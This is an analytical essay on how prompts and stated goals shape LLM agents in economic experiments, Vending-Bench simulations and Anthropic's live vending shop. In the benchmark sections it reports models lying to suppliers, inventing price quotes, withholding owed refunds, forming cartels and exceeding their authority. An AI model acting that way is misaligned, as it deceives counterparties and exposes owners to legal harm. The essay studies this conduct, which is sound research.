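The same arithmetic exaggerates the differences between models. If four agents each independently pick the payoff-maximizing action 97% of the time, they reach the equilibrium in about 90% of games. That share falls to about 65% if each agent picks it 90% of the time, and to 6% if each picks it half the time. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B may have picked the payoff-maximizing action fairly often and still scored zero, particularly if agents in one role consistently chose a different action.

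Manoranjan and Gaikwad do not establish why only the Qwen models responded. Llama and Mistral used many game-theoretic terms in their explanations, so they had recognized the kind of problem, but they may have been worse at turning a table with 16 entries into a decision. The Qwen models didn't calculate reliably either. In the scenarios where the environmental choices were the equilibrium, Qwen-32B fell from 96.1% to 16.6% when the researchers showed anonymous players the payoffs, and Qwen-7B fell from 95.6% to 52.7%. An agent that followed the payoffs correctly would have succeeded there too. Part of the 90% may therefore reflect a tendency to choose the selfish-looking option once the prompt describes a strategic game.

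All four models are small (7 to 32 billion parameters), and Manoranjan and Gaikwad leave open whether larger models would behave the same way. The GPT-5.1 sellers responded far more consistently to their objectives, but their prompts contained no competing role.

Text that gives a model an identity does not always change what the model does. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues had 17 open models play a bargaining game under five personality profiles, from least to most selfish, and compared the models' 400,000 decisions with those of 4,166 people. A profile could change how a model explained its choices without changing the choices.

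### Offers in the ultimatum game

That bargaining game was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of, say, 100 coins. If the responder accepts, they divide the coins as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. But people usually offer close to half, and responders often reject low offers.

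Kitadai, Tsurusaki and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Novel Methodology in Economic Experiments*, simulated this game with GPT-3.5. According to *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues, 2024), the study ran 1,000 simulations in each of 40 settings, which varied how the prompt described the payment, whether it told the agent to maximize its profit, and how random the model's output was. The offers were most like people's when the prompt did not tell the agent to maximize its profit. The later paper doesn't report how many coins higher or lower the offers were with that instruction.

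None of the 40 settings reproduced the way people respond to offers. The simulated responders barely distinguished between good and bad offers, and often rejected offers of more than half the coins. Neither a wish for money nor resentment at a stingy offer can explain those rejections. The researchers attributed the results to weak reasoning.

The 2024 experiment left out the profit instruction and changed the style of prompting. When given only the rules, nearly every GPT-4 agent offered 50 coins. After agents saw ten decisions by real players, each with a reason attached, the most common offer was usually 40. Since a prompt can change an agent's offer by ten coins without stating an objective, small changes in other experiments are harder to attribute to the objective.

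Changing the model can have an effect of about the same size. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, also gave no profit instruction. GPT-4o's offers centered on 40 coins and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 50, while Gemini 2.5 Pro offered almost exclusively 40. They then gave each agent the measured traits of a real person from an American survey, such as altruism and risk aversion. GPT-4o's most common offer moved towards 50, and Gemini's settled at 50. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, also found large differences between models, which they could predict once they accounted for the size of the stakes and whether the opponent was human or AI. According to BFI's research brief of the same title (2026), the models' behavior ranges from keeping as much as possible to giving away considerably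 more than half.

An offer of half the coins is ambiguous in the same way as a discount. Suppose a proposer believes that responders always accept 50 coins and accept 30 only half of the time. By its beliefs, offering 30 earns it 35 coins on average, and offering 50 earns it 50. A proposer that cared only about its own coins would therefore make the equal offer, and an observer who didn't know its beliefs could easily mistake it for fair-minded.

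### Two wordings of one profit goal

The experiments described so far changed the agent's goal. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) kept the goal the same and changed how the prompt described it. Two agents repeatedly set prices for two competing firms. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales but was not given the formula linking prices to sales. The prompt told each agent in ordinary language to maximize long-term profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

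The owner's goal was the same in both versions of the prompt, which differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. The profit text repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while the volume text correctly noted that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Agents with the profit text consistently charged more and made more money, with profits close to what a monopolist who owned both firms would have earned.

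The researchers traced some of this difference to the agents' written reasoning. With the profit text, agents wrote more about avoiding price wars. To check whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound a session to an earlier point, replaced the agent's latest reasoning with a passage about price wars from another session, and let it continue. The agent then raised its prices substantially. Inserting passages about undercutting the competitor lowered prices. The wording still affected prices with a much newer model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, and with instructions to discount the future.

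Repeating the profit goal helped both firms in this two-firm market, which complicates any attempt to estimate an objective gap by rewriting a prompt. If an owner adds the missing terms and profit rises, some of the gain may come from the emphasis of the new text, even if the agent already understood the goal. The result also supports Andon Labs' impression that reminding a vending agent of its profit goal is useful. But the effect of a reminder evidently depends on the market, since the own-payoff line was associated with lower profits among Erlei and Meub's four competing sellers.

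Neither text specifies whether the owner would accept prices that look like collusion. The agents filled in that legal limit in a way that favored her profits but might create legal problems for her. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, has told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Instructions that people write themselves

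Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra studied what happens when ordinary people write the instructions, instead of economists choosing between carefully matched paragraphs. In their experimental marketplace, participants wrote prompts for buyer and seller agents, which then negotiated on their behalf. According to Imas, outcomes varied, if anything, more than when people negotiated with each other, although one might have expected agents to make them more uniform.

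*Agentic Interactions* reports that the gender and personality of the people who wrote the agents' instructions explained a substantial part of the outcomes, even though the agents had no information about who the writers were. The effects sometimes ran in the opposite direction from those in negotiations between people. The writers also differed in their ability to instruct an agent to pursue what they wanted. Imas, Lee and Misra call this ability "machine fluency" and see a potential for "specification hazard" in these differences, a term used in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025).

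For the shops, this suggests that the size of an objective gap depends partly on the owner. Two owners who want the same thing could use the same model and get different results because one explains it better. In this marketplace, however, a person's goals, knowledge of bargaining and skill at explaining all affected the agent only through one piece of text, so a weak result could come from a poorly described goal or from a bad strategy that was clearly described.

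### How large the effects are

The experiments measure different things, so their numbers don't share a scale. Still, the clearest results fall into a pattern.

| Experiment | Change in the text | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Erlei and Meub, 16 rounds without rules or recognition | Own-payoff line added | Undertreatment from 99.8% to 100% |
| The same market | Own payoff replaced by fairness | Undertreatment from 100% to 1.7% |
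| Manoranjan and Gaikwad, Qwen-32B in pollution scenarios with visible payoffs | Role replaced by an instruction to use the payoffs | Equilibrium from 0% to 90% of games |
| So, eight models judging a safety warning | Profit named as the primary objective | Judgments that dismissed the risk up 6.8 points |

The effects are very large when the new text gives the agent a different goal, and small when it names a goal the agent was already pursuing. So's result lies in between, perhaps because a financial assistant gives profit some weight even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The prompts in the live shops already named profit, so this evidence suggests that stating the goal again would change little and that the useful additions would be the weights and limits the prompts lacked. The main evidence against this is the pricing experiment, where simply repeating the goal raised profits.

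Changing the model while keeping the text the same can matter just as much. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two models bid in an auction whose rules make it best to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One model did so in every trial. The other bid close to that value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials. A prompt that states the objective clearly enough for one model may not do so for another.

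### What a shop adds

Customers in Erlei and Meub's market could only see prices and choose, so nobody could argue with the sellers, as in the budgeting task. The competing firms in the pricing experiment communicated only through their prices. The live shops, by contrast, lost money largely in conversations. A model that cheats a silent customer may still give in to one who writes to it, because it then has a request to agree to.

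The agents in these experiments were also working for themselves, since the prompt used the phrase "your own payoff". A shop agent collects money for someone else, and it's unclear whether a model would pursue an owner's profit as ruthlessly. The line in Claudius's prompt that comes closest to "your own payoff" calls Claudius the owner, but it didn't make Claudius ruthless.

The laboratory also removed most practical difficulties. Each seller could read the cost of both repairs in its instructions, and every question came with an accurate record of its past rounds. Even so, the own-payoff sellers priced themselves out of the single-round market, so removing these difficulties doesn't guarantee competence.

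A small change to Erlei and Meub's market would test what matters most for the shops, which is whether a clearly stated objective stops sellers from giving discounts to customers who ask. Each customer could send the seller one message before the seller sets a price. If uninstructed sellers then gave discounts and sellers told to pursue their own payoff refused, that would be good evidence that better wording of the objective could fix the problem. If both kinds of seller gave discounts equally often, an owner could clearly instruct an agent to maximize profit and still lose money to customers who asked for a lower price.

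## Simulated businesses with one stated target: earnings and conduct

The sellers in the laboratory market played at most 16 rounds and could read every cost in their instructions, whereas a shop agent makes thousands of decisions over months and has to find out the costs itself. Andon Labs, the company behind the live shops, has built simulations in which the agent also works for a long time and has to find information itself. The later simulations tell the agent exactly how it will be scored. If agents lose money mainly because nobody has told them how they will be judged, they should do well in these later simulations.

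### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders from them by email, and sends a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. The agent can read only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, but it can save notes and look them up. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

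The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a usual price, the daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price changes. If ten cans of soda sell each day at the usual price of $2.50 and the elasticity is –2, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by 20%, to eight cans. The simulation then adjusts the result for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and adds some noise. The agent doesn't see any of these numbers and has to learn them from its sales.

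The score was the agent's net worth, meaning its cash, the cash still in the machine, and its unsold stock valued at the price it had paid. Each model had five runs. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also did it once, for five hours.

| Who ran the machine | Average net worth at the end | Lowest | Average share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
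| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Net worth includes unsold stock, so an agent that buys goods and never sells them loses only the daily fee. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products instead of restocking the machine from its storeroom. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash. The paper doesn't print the instructions, so we can't tell whether the agents were told that unsold stock would count.

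The worst runs don't look like misunderstandings of the goal, because the agents' actions would not serve any objective an owner might have. Most of these runs began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived because it was the delivery date, although the goods came later that day. In one such run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, after the same mistake, sent a supplier a "1-second notice" demanding $30,926.50. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini described its next step in words instead of calling the tool.

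Backlund and Petersson also looked at whether the agents broke down because their memory was full. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than a smaller one. This is some evidence against a full context window as the cause of the newsroom agent's collapse, although nobody in the simulation filled the window with forged documents.

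### Judged on the bank balance alone

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores an agent by its bank balance after one simulated year. Andon Labs says it clarified the scoring so that agents know exactly what to optimize. The prompt tells the agent that it works for a company called Vendings and Stuff and that its primary goal is to maximize profits and its bank balance over the year. The agent is also told that it will be "judged solely" on the balance at the end, and that unrealized profits don't count.

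Those sentences specify most of the terms in the owner's formula that Claudius's prompt left open. The horizon is one year. A dollar earned in the first month counts as much as one earned in the last, so the discount factor δ is 1. Stock left over at the end of the year is worth nothing, and goodwill counts only if it brings in money before then. Because the agent can rank any two final balances, it has a stated objective in the sense used here.

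The goal statement, like "maximize your payoff" in the investment example, doesn't specify how much risk to take. Andon Labs publishes averages, so a risky plan with a high average scores well, but an agent that sees only its own year might reasonably prefer a safer plan. The goal statement also leaves out which methods the company would accept.

Radio Royal's February 2026 coverage of the results quotes a blunter prompt, which told the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its balance after a year. A higher final balance is better under both wordings, but "whatever it takes" also seems to allow more methods. The pricing experiment with two texts for one profit goal showed that such a difference in wording can change behavior.

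Besides changing the score, Andon Labs drew on its live machines to add suppliers who quote absurd prices or switch the terms, late deliveries, wholesalers that go out of business, and customers who write to demand refunds. It also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders. Any difference between the two versions could therefore come from the clearer goal, the harder simulation or the better tools.

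### The scores and the $63,000 estimate

Each figure below is an average over several simulated years. The last column compares that average with roughly $63,000, which is what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn in a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Reported | Model | Average balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record until February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
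| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the $11,182 to a competitive simulation in which several models run vending machines side by side. Andon Labs' leaderboard gives $11,181.87 for the version in which each model works alone, so the figure isn't from the competition. Opus 5's lead of $245 over Opus 4.7 is well within the margins of more than $1,000 that Andon Labs lists beside both scores.

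Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 an average of $9,235, less than Opus 5 or Opus 4.7 made.

If $63,000 is a fair estimate of what a competent manager would earn, GPT-6 Astra falls about $47,500 short. This shortfall is the skill gap, V* – V_full, because the prompt already includes the score and the horizon. The leaderboard can't show the objective gap because every model on it has the same stated goal, so there is no V_loose to compare.

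Part of the skill is purchasing. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by haggling or changing supplier. Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda in one run, while GPT-5.1 bought cans for $2.40, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In the earlier soda example, with ten sales a day at $2.50 and an elasticity of –2, an agent that pays $1.35 does best to charge $2.55 and earns about $11.50 a day. An agent with the same stated target that pays $2.40 does best at about $3.08 and earns about $3.65.

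The $63,000 deserves some suspicion because it is an estimate of what a strategy could earn, not a result that a person achieved. The people who made the estimate also built the simulation, so they may have assumed knowledge of customers and suppliers that a newcomer would have to learn through failed orders. The estimate works out at about $173 a day over a year, against about $42.50 for GPT-6 Astra. The only person in the 2025 paper who did the original task ended with $844, less than Sonnet's average. One beginner working for five hours is weak evidence of what a skilled manager could do, but the result is a reason not to treat $63,000 as ordinary human performance. If a competent manager could make $25,000 under the same conditions, Astra's skill gap would shrink from $47,500 to about $9,500.

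Part of an agent's shortfall may also come from refusing to do profitable things rather than from a lack of skill. An agent that won't lie to its suppliers, for instance, gives up whatever the lies would have saved.

### What the agents did for the money

Opus 5.5 sometimes invented prices when negotiating. On day 200 of one run, it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had for months charged prices about 21% lower than those it had really paid. It had bought from that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. Such lies can be profitable. In the soda example, lowering the cost from $1.35 to $1.00 would raise the best possible profit from about $11.50 to about $15 a day.

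Models also misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it made the statement, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up. By that standard, Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers as well, and it wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had never paid for, and sold stock it had promised to remove.

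Customers who wanted refunds often didn't get them. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't pay, on the grounds that "every dollar matters". According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a run, so paying refunds cost GPT-5.6 Sol little, and withholding them can't explain much of any model's score.

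The price agreements occurred in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, where agents run machines at the same location and can write to one another, trade and cooperate. Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to sell bottled water at $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one.

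The stated objective gives agents a reason both to make such agreements and to break them. Suppose two machines share 20 customers a day, each customer buys one can at any price up to $3, and the agents pay $1 per can. If both charge $3, each earns $20 a day. In a price war at $1.50, each earns $5. An agent that breaks the agreement by charging $2.90 gets all 20 customers and earns $38 that day, but may start a price war. On the last day of the year, it gains $18 by breaking the agreement and loses nothing, because only the balance that evening counts. An owner who meant to stay in business would also consider the profits a price war would cost the following year.

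The models that behaved worst did not always earn the most.

| Model | Earnings when working alone | Conduct Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | The prices it cited to suppliers were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking tactics |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Price-fixing, but no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lies to suppliers, price-fixing |
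| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, cartels, unpaid refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lies to suppliers, unpaid goods kept |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, while Fable 5 lied and still did poorly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, summarized in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Dishonesty may sometimes help a model, as it did with the $1.00 soda, but an agent evidently doesn't need it to match the highest current earnings.

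### Why the better-behaved Opus 4.8 earned less

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the earlier models' deceptive behavior and earned much less. But the losses the company describes have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated and often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there when sales stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

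Better negotiation might have involved some lying, but an agent doesn't need to lie to stock its machine or check a wholesaler before paying it. Anthropic had left out the part of the training it gave Opus 4.7 that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, after finding that this part contributed to dishonesty and other misbehavior. In a post collected by Backlist, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that the explanation for the lower score is in the model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each new model. He added that weakness against adversarial agents was one of the ways the model failed. The omission could therefore have made the model both more honest and worse at business, without either causing the other.

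Andon Labs also ran Opus 4.8 with its reasoning effort lowered from "Max" to "High". It earned much more at "High", though still less than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it produced about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its context window sooner, and the software had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made the agent forget things. The extra tokens may also have reduced earnings directly, since *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a short summary of the benchmark, mentions a charge of $100 per million output tokens in the prompt. The goal was the same at both settings, so the large difference in earnings has nothing to do with how well the agent understood it.

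### Obedience or a failure to infer limits

Andon Labs wrote that the balance alone would decide the agent's score. An agent that takes this literally will conclude that a refund is worth paying only if it brings in at least as much money later. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails to save money and tokens because it saw no clear penalty. Agents in the Arena could report problems to management, but according to TechRepublic, every message received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing ever happened. On this reading, the agents followed the prompt, and the fault lies in the prompt, which left out things Andon Labs cared about.

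The opposite reading starts from what people normally mean. Someone who hires a manager and asks for the highest possible profit isn't asking for fraud, just as someone who orders peas isn't agreeing to pay for rotten ones. The prompt names an employer that operates machines in various locations, and a real company like that would suffer if its manager cheated customers or fixed prices. An agent that treats its instructions as evidence of what the company wants, as the robot that avoided the lava did, should have taken these unwritten limits into account.

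The models' reasoning supports the second reading, at least for some of the conduct, because it shows they knew a limit existed without being told in the prompt. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later proposed similar arrangements anyway. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considering a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

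The agents also did not treat the balance as the only thing that mattered. Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The instruction to maximize the balance gave it no reason to refuse, so it must have applied some limits of its own. Andon Labs speculates that these limits depend on how easily others could detect the behavior, since quiet price coordination is harder to flag than outright fraud, but warns that one evaluation can't establish this.

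The best defense of the agents is that they often knew the business was not real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, and Opus 4.8 argued that the simulation permitted competitors to coordinate their prices. Nobody loses money when a simulated customer doesn't get a refund, so a model that withholds one here could still pay real customers. The conduct is therefore weaker evidence about live shops, but it isn't entirely excused, because an agent that acts on a guess that nobody is real will do harm whenever the guess is wrong.

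Whether the misconduct counts as part of the objective gap depends on who the principal is. Andon Labs wants to learn how models behave, so a run full of invented quotes serves its purpose. Vendings and Stuff, the fictional business, would be worse off than its balance suggests, because the score leaves out legal claims and angry suppliers. The leaderboard would not show this gap, because an agent that saves $100 by ignoring refunds scores $100 higher.

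TechRepublic recommends writing limits into the instructions, such as no false claims to counterparties, no price coordination and no refusal of valid refunds. As evidence that this can work, it cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behavior of the models tested. However, a written limit doesn't guarantee compliance, since the live vending agents gave discounts against explicit instructions.

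In the live business, Claudius gave away stock to anyone who asked persistently, while in simulations Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 avoided paying refunds they owed. Both kinds of agent received messages from customers who wanted money, so not every model tries to please whoever is writing in every setting. But the comparison mixes several changes, since the newer models had different training, a score to maximize and customers they could recognize as simulated. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that integrity mattered more than the gains from collusion. The same model gave everything away in the newsroom after the fake board meeting. Both behaviors fit a model that tries to behave well but is easily deceived about what that requires.

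### Other ways of wording the goal

The Arena's goal, unlike the single-player version's, might encourage sabotage. TechRepublic reports that Andon Labs told each model to make more money than the others. An agent that cares only about its lead over a rival gains as much by costing the rival $100 as by earning $100, so it has a reason to send competitors to expensive suppliers. However, Andon Labs says it scores each agent individually, so the agent's own balance still matters. In four games in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more alone, as one would expect when agents share customers and start price wars.

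In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and "compete to make the most profit in the real world". The goal is as plain as in Vending-Bench 2, but the agents also choose what to sell. Eight of the businesses on the benchmark's page, including a same-day printer of funeral programs, had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, and the page doesn't show how a person would have done with the same budget. Still, these agents had no existing shop with colleagues to please, so misplaced generosity probably doesn't explain why they had almost no customers.

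*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a company, a budget, a browser and the goal of making money, and examined how they behaved when the company lost money. Many of the simulated businesses went bankrupt. The researchers found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them, and that the available ways to recover were often harmful, such as activities on the dark web. The goal stayed the same throughout, so an owner who tests an agent only while its business is doing well may not learn how it will pursue that goal after losses.

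## What changed when the live shop got targets, rules and a manager

In the simulations, Andon Labs told the agents how it would score their year, but the first prompt for Claudius, Anthropic's office shopkeeper, contained little beyond an instruction to make a profit and stay solvent. In the shop's second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the two companies wrote down more of what they wanted and also gave the shop newer models, better software and two more agents. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

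### The additions

One of the new agents was Seymour Cash, the manager that also took part in the newspaper trial. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or never selling at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for agents. In one message the manager announced a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter. This gave Claudius a time horizon, which the published part of its first prompt lacked. But an agent can raise revenue without making a profit, for example by selling $10 items for $9.

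The same message contained the rule "No pricing under 50% margin", which rules out that approach. Retailers normally measure margin as a share of the price, so an item that costs $10 must sell for at least $20. An agent that measured it as a share of the cost would charge $15. The message includes no definition of the term, and Anthropic doesn't report how many prices complied. The shop sold its own branded hats very cheaply, and Anthropic isn't sure why. The manager put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, but the correct gap was $12,350.80.

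Anthropic changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. Claudius became reliable at setting prices that kept a margin, as long as customers dealt with it in good faith. Purchase prices gave Claudius information without changing its objective, so if this change fixed the pricing, Claudius had sold metal cubes below cost in the first phase largely because it lacked skill or tools. Clothius, a new agent that designed merchandise, even made a profit on some types of tungsten cube, though this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a machine to etch logos on them.

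When a customer asked for a new product, the prompt required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Anthropic ranks this procedure among the most effective changes. Prices went up and the promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares the procedure to bureaucracy, which gives a company a memory of past mistakes. A new tool for payment links also let Claudius collect the money before ordering anything.

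Anthropic also used "more aggressive prompting" to stop the two agents from chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Better prompts helped reduce Claudius's unwise discounts, but Anthropic gives no figure for the effect of the prompts alone.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. The manager refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

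Economists' standard explanation for this kind of shift comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991), which studied an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, the teachers put more effort into the test and less into everything else, such as encouraging curiosity. A strong incentive can therefore be worse than a weak one, and a flat wage is sometimes best.

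In the messages that Anthropic published, the manager's rules covered prices and losses on sales but not money that the shop gave back after a sale. Claudius earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so the model fits only loosely. As in the model, though, an agent with two ways to please a customer will use the second if a target penalizes the first.

Suppose a customer complains about the wait for a $20 item. The agent can do nothing, take $5 off, or refund the whole price. The scores below are invented and combine the customer's satisfaction with the agent's concern for the shop's money.

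| Answer | Agent's score with no target | Agent's score when a discount costs it 4 points | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| $5 discount | 3 | –1 | $5 |
| Full refund | 2 | 2 | $20 |

The target makes the agent switch from giving the discount to giving the refund, so discounts fall to zero and the owner's loss quadruples. If the owner extends the penalty to refunds, a refund scores –2 and the agent does nothing, unless it thinks of a store credit that scores above zero.

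Whether the real shop gained or lost from the shift depends on numbers that Anthropic didn't publish. If discounts were $5 each and refunds $20 each, a shop that had been giving 100 discounts and 10 refunds a month would save $400 on discounts and pay out $400 more in refunds. If it had been giving only five refunds a month, it would gain $200.

The multitask account fits Anthropic's figures, but some of the increase in refunds may have had ordinary causes. A shop that sells more will refund more even if the same share of its orders go wrong, and the figures are counts, not refunds per order. Some customers may also have been owed refunds for late deliveries.

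Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer can do better by separating duties that are easy to measure from those that are not. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. But Anthropic divided the work by product, not by how easily it could measure the results, so this only weakly supports the theory.

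### The onion contract

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager called the idea "brilliant" and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January, and the two sides would settle any difference from the fixed price. If the price rose to $0.80, the shop would pay him $60, and if it fell to $0.50, he would pay the shop $60.

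Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. The manager cancelled the plan and apologized for the "initial overreach".

An owner could not be expected to think of onion futures when writing a vending machine's prompt, and listing every law that might apply to a shop would take too long. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give both problems as reasons why contracts are incomplete. Another of their reasons is that some of the facts that matter can't be verified. The shop's owner would want to forbid discounts for customers who would have paid full price, for example, but no record shows who those customers are.

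She could write "obey the law", which is short and covers the onion proposal, but it would help only if the agent connected the engineer's friendly suggestion with a 1958 statute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to draw on the laws and customs that fill such gaps when people deal with each other. Here the agents had only a colleague who happened to know about the law and spoke up.

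The profit goal, like the law, was a reason to refuse the contract, and the agents missed both. The manager took $0.65 as the middle of its suppliers' price range. If that estimate was right, the shop could expect to gain nothing on average while bearing the risk of a price rise. The manager that approved this deal also issued the 50% margin rule.

Claudius ran into similar limits on its authority after an employee reported thefts from the fridge. It tried to hire him as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no power to employ anyone. When a colleague pointed this out, it replied that the plan would have needed the manager's approval anyway.

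### Five ways to state what the owner wants

The second phase mixed several ways of stating an objective. Suppose an item costs the shop $10 and lists at $20, and a customer offers $18. If the agent refuses, the customer may still pay full price. The table shows what each kind of instruction implies for a customer who probably would and for one who might not.

| Instruction | 85% chance that he pays $20 | 50% chance that he pays $20 |
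|---|---|---|
| One number: maximize profit | Refuse ($8.50 against $8) | Accept ($8 against $5) |
| Weighted scorecard: profit plus half of the customer's saving | Accept (9 points against 8.5) | Accept (9 points against 5) |
| Hard limit: no margin under 50% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Procedure: check costs and competitors' prices before answering | Not settled | Not settled |
| Duty to ask | The owner decides | The owner decides |

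The hard limit costs the owner $3 on the doubtful customer, but with it the agent needs to know only what the item cost. The first two instructions require the agent to guess the customer's intentions, and customers have good reason to mislead it.

A single target is easy to state and check, but it still needs a stated time horizon. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson acknowledged that the agents in the first Vending-Bench had no information about the limit on the length of a run. xAI's model Grok 4 took few actions per simulated day, so its business ran for more days before reaching the limit. The host estimated that Grok made about four times as much money as the human player, over perhaps five times as many days. Its high score therefore owed a lot to a slow pace that happened to suit the limit.

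A clear number also can't supply customers, which the businesses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench almost entirely lacked.

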